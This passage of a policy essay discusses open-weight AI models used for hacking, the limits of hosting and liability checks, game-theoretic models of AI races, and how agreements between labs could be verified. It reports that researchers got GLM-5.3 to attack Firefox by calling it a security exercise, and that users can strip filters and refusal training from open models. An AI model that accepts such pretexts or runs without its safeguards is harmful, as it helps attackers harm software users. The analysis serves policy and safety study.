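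The second view seems more likely. Lambert, writing about Kimi K3 in his newsletter Interconnects, credited Moonshot with applying known methods well, such as improving its data, algorithms and training environments. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had little chance to copy Mythos directly, since Anthropic restricted that model to selected organisations, but Z.ai could still have learned a good deal from weaker American models that anyone could pay to use.

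The answer affects how long a restriction can last. If distillation explains most of the progress, American companies could lengthen the lag by checking customers' identities and limiting suspicious bulk requests, though this would also inconvenience researchers who need to ask a model thousands of questions. If the progress comes mainly from Chinese companies' own skill at training models, the same measures would inconvenience researchers just as much and give defenders very little extra time.

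### What oversight remains

The best chance to check an open model comes before its release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Z.ai also added filters and monitoring, which users who run their own copies can leave out, and refusal training, which they can remove.

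A useful test therefore has to examine what a model can do after someone has tampered with it, as OpenAI's did, and its results have to be able to change the decision about releasing the model. The British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised release of the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking, but they had no authority over Moonshot. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against it. Such a ban would not have removed copies of Chinese models in other countries.

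Hosting companies offer another check. Many people don't own enough chips to run open models themselves, so they use companies that run the models on rented machines. These companies can identify customers, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic can. So far this has not worked well. Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that the Firefox attacks were a security exercise, and none of the hosting companies they used, including Z.ai, stopped them.

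Hosting companies will also lose influence over a model as it becomes easier to run at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models released a year or less before. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running its own copy has to control access, keep logs and watch for misuse itself. An organisation such as a bank can take these precautions, but criminals running their own copies have no reason to.

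That leaves liability, the duty to pay for harm. Seger and colleagues listed it among the ways governments could make developers take care. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which offers the model "as is" and disclaims responsibility for damage. A hospital that was attacked and had never accepted the licence would not normally be bound by it. To win damages, though, the hospital would have to show which model the attackers had used and that the developer, rather than the attackers, should pay. It might then have to enforce the judgment in China.

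European law would not help the hospital much. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Courts would have to decide whether that exemption covers a company that gives away its weights and sells a hosted version of the same model. Hosting companies are easier to hold responsible, since they have paying customers and records of what the model did. A law could make them pay damages if they ignored obvious attacks, although careful criminals would then run the model on their own chips.

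## Whether secrecy or openness makes a race safer

Secrecy can keep a dangerous AI model from attackers, but it also affects how careful developers are while they compete. In a race, several developers try to build a powerful AI first, and each can save time by skipping precautions. Seeing a rival's progress might reassure a developer that it has time to be careful, or frighten it into taking fewer precautions. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to study which is more likely. The numbers in these models are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet precisely measure things like a company's level of safety.

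### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

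A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. Once the leader has chosen s, the second team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so this option is worth (1 − e)s to the second team.
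- It can overtake the leader by taking more risk. Because it starts d behind, its own safety level has to be slightly below s − d, and this option is worth the same amount.

Overtaking benefits the second team if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore settles at s = d/e, the most safety it can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Less safety would add risk for no benefit. If d is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

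With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, so the AI has a 40% chance of being safe. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own s to 0.2, and winning that way is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If enmity rises to 1, the AI has only a 20% chance of being safe, and the leader would need to double its lead to 0.4 to get back to 40%.

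### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks while strong teams are careful, because a strong team will probably win anyway. With two teams, each chooses a safety level s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams.

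If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, s. Cutting s by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2e), again capped at 1.

Applying the formulas to two teams gives these chances of disaster:

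| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the first row but less safe in the last two. When capabilities are private, the winner takes big risks only if both teams are weak, whereas when they are public, it does so whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so private knowledge becomes the safer of the two.

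Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Companies can't easily return to that position. They can test one another's public models but know much less about unreleased ones. The present race is therefore somewhere between the last two columns, where more information could make it safer or more dangerous.

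### If a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the simple model, even a tiny lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a number, m, that sets how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. A team with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m becomes very large, the results match the earlier formula, s = d/e.

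They found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a team's chance of winning. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m, which measures decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and a team that learns it is far behind may stop doing so. When a small lead almost guarantees a win, rivals that know they are close sacrifice nearly all their safety.

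Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War arms races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead and sped up its own programme.

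These cases fit the theory, but they were picked to illustrate it, and building more missiles is not the same as cutting back on safety. The Manhattan Project fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. In the model, a team that learns its rival has dropped out should become more careful. Large projects may keep racing out of habit, or find another reason to hurry.

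The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also doubtful for AI, since the company in second place trains and uses powerful models too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well. If both teams' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither team knows its capability, each chooses a safety level up to 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions matter. This is because a losing team's precautions now help its rival succeed, which the team has little reason to want.

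### If safety takes time

Precautions do not always slow a developer down. Customers want reliable models, so some safety work also improves the product. Other safety work needs time more than effort, because researchers have to study one model before they can make the next one safe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs from the time AI automates the engineering of AI models until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates throughout, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. In the model, racing labs spend half their computing power on making AI more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

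The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. If it were 25%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%. The comparison between racing and cooperating is more useful than the figures themselves because its direction is the same in both cases.

Gan also finds that extra safety work loses some of its benefit because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The labs would use the other 75% of their computing power to make AI more capable, leaving none to serve customers. No real company could afford that, so the model probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the finding is a good reason to doubt that the safety audits in September's White House Accord would slow the race, because the Accord does not limit speed.

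### If rivals can respond to each other

The teams in the original model choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements, whereas real companies can watch one another for years and change their plans.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone does not restrain a race, because it does not affect either side's choice. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous AI anyway, a country that holds back suffers the same catastrophe and also loses the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that a country's own racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The first argument therefore holds only if a country's choice does not affect what its rival does.

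In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a binding agreement. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

Suppose that a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety improves at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The result depends on that risk:

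- Below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain pacing, because the extra profit from racing is worth the danger.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, pacing can last but constant racing can't, since a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

The middle range is the most interesting for policy, because there the firms might escape a race just by becoming confident that the other will hold back, and for that they need information. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, it can secretly build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. When the risk is 5.5% a year and firms discount future profits by 15% a year, pacing breaks down if progress stays hidden for more than about a year. When the risk is 7%, pacing survives even if progress stays hidden for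 nearly five years.

This largely reverses the earlier warning about information. Knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous if a team can only use that knowledge to decide how much risk to take, but it becomes useful if the team can promise to slow down for as long as its rival does and can check that the rival is slowing down.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than restraint by all of them. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slowed to the cooperative level, the other two would cut the share of their computing power spent on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would be 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed down.

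*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes another option, a trade in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep the bargain because they would lose by breaking it. This works only if the leader can share something that would not help its rival catch up in the dangerous area. For AI, medical discoveries might qualify, but a better training method would not.

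### Sharing methods, safety work and capabilities

In these models, information mostly means knowledge of how far each team has got. Bostrom distinguishes this from knowledge of how to build AI and how to make it safe.

Sharing methods and code narrows the gap between competitors, which makes it harder for the leader to pause. Bostrom imagines a team that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. In a close race, it would lose its lead by waiting. With open-weight models only a few months behind, a developer that waited that long with nothing stronger in reserve would be overtaken by models that anyone can download. A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable.

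But sharing might also make rivals friendlier. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share the benefits of AI have less reason to put speed before safety. In the formula s = d/e, safety equals the lead divided by enmity. If openness cuts a lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity stays at 0.5, safety falls from 40% to 20%. If enmity also halves, to 0.25, safety stays at 40%. Openness therefore helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Publishing a training method clearly helps competitors catch up, but there is much less reason to think it weakens their desire to win.

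Gan is more favourable to an extreme form of openness, in which every lab publishes every advance at once. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and the labs would slow down as much as under a common rule. Gan points out that real publication falls short of this, because labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read the results too. Partial openness could therefore be worse than either extreme, since it narrows the leader's margin without removing the prize for coming first.

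Bostrom thought early openness might do little harm, because the methods would spread anyway before AI became dangerous. A developer could stop sharing its work later. But if everyone knows this, its early openness is not a believable promise to share the most valuable results. His argument is also weaker now than in 2017, because published methods may have much less time to spread before they matter.

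Safety work is the easiest kind of research to share. Bostrom argues that outsiders are especially useful for it because developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its capabilities. Developers can see when an AI fails to write working code, but a hidden flaw might not show up until it causes harm. Sharing safety work becomes risky only if it reveals too much about how to build the AI.

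Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare, and shows officials when to step in. But Bostrom warns that it could also intensify the race, and that governments might use the knowledge to take over a leading project. Whether a takeover would be good or bad depends on who would otherwise control the AI.

### Publishing a danger

Anthropic gives developers time to fix a software flaw before publishing it. This helps defenders because the flaw has a definite location, one developer can repair it, and users can install the repair. The success of this practice does not necessarily justify publishing every dangerous ability found in AI research so that society can defend itself.

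The rule works only if defenders can act on the news faster than attackers can. If a paper describes a cheap way to imitate voices, banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but families will still trust familiar voices on the phone. If a paper describes how to make a virus more contagious, developing and distributing a vaccine could take many months.

What attackers already know also matters. Suppose attackers would discover a danger on their own in 90 days. If defenders need 14 days to fix it after publication, publishing today exposes people for those 14 days but protects them before attackers would have found it. If the fix takes a year, publishing today gives attackers an extra 90 days. In both cases, it is better to tell only the people who can write the fix, provided there are few enough of them to keep the secret.

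Even software does not always meet these conditions, as the long queue of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing shows. When a danger has no fix, researchers can still publish that it exists and how serious it is, while withholding the instructions. This lets governments pay for defences, although learning that something is possible may encourage some attackers to look for it.

### What to share and what to withhold

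| Argument | Share | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities, if enmity is low and cutting corners gives a big advantage | Capabilities, if enmity is high or skill matters more |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities, while luck still matters | Capabilities, once a small lead would decide the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Progress on unreleased models | Nothing that rivals need to check each other's progress |
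| Gan | Every advance, immediately, if all labs do the same | Advances from foreign rivals outside the arrangement |
| Bostrom | Safety methods, goals and plans | Methods and code, late in the race |
| Attackers and defenders | Dangers that defenders can fix quickly | Instructions for exploiting the rest |

The main conflict is over whether to disclose capabilities. Early disclosure seems better to me when there is a realistic chance of an agreement, because rivals can't keep a promise to slow down if neither can see what the other is doing. Without that chance, telling a close competitor exactly how far it needs to get could make both sides reckless. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

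A company can reveal that it has built a stronger model without revealing how. It would be sensible for competing companies to publish safety findings, show capabilities to trusted inspectors, and keep their most powerful training methods private. This would preserve the leader's option to pause, but it would also leave a few companies with a great deal of power, so the inspectors would need to report to someone other than the companies.

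### What an agreement would have to verify

Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of other American AI companies now support pacing AI development. More than 1,300 people have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. An agreement would need several of these tools.

Gan's rule limits the share of computing power that labs can use to make AI more capable, so inspectors would need to measure that share. To tell research apart from work for customers, they would need records of what ran on the machines and a way to confirm that the records were complete. They would also need to find any undeclared data centres.

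Since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, inspectors would also have to test unreleased models regularly, including unfinished ones. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator such as METR, a group that tests AI models, work inside the company. This would shorten the time a company could hide a lead. The evaluator could tell the other companies only whether a model had exceeded an agreed limit, so they would learn nothing about how to build it.

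The checks would have to catch cheating early enough for rivals to respond. An annual inspection would be little use if a company could build a decisive lead in six months. Rivals would also need a response they were willing to carry out, such as resuming their own research or cutting off the cheat's supply of chips. Resuming research is the more believable threat, but carrying it out would restart the race.

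*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Companies and governments would therefore find it easier to admit inspectors before they think the race is nearly over, when an inspector's mistake would still do them little harm.
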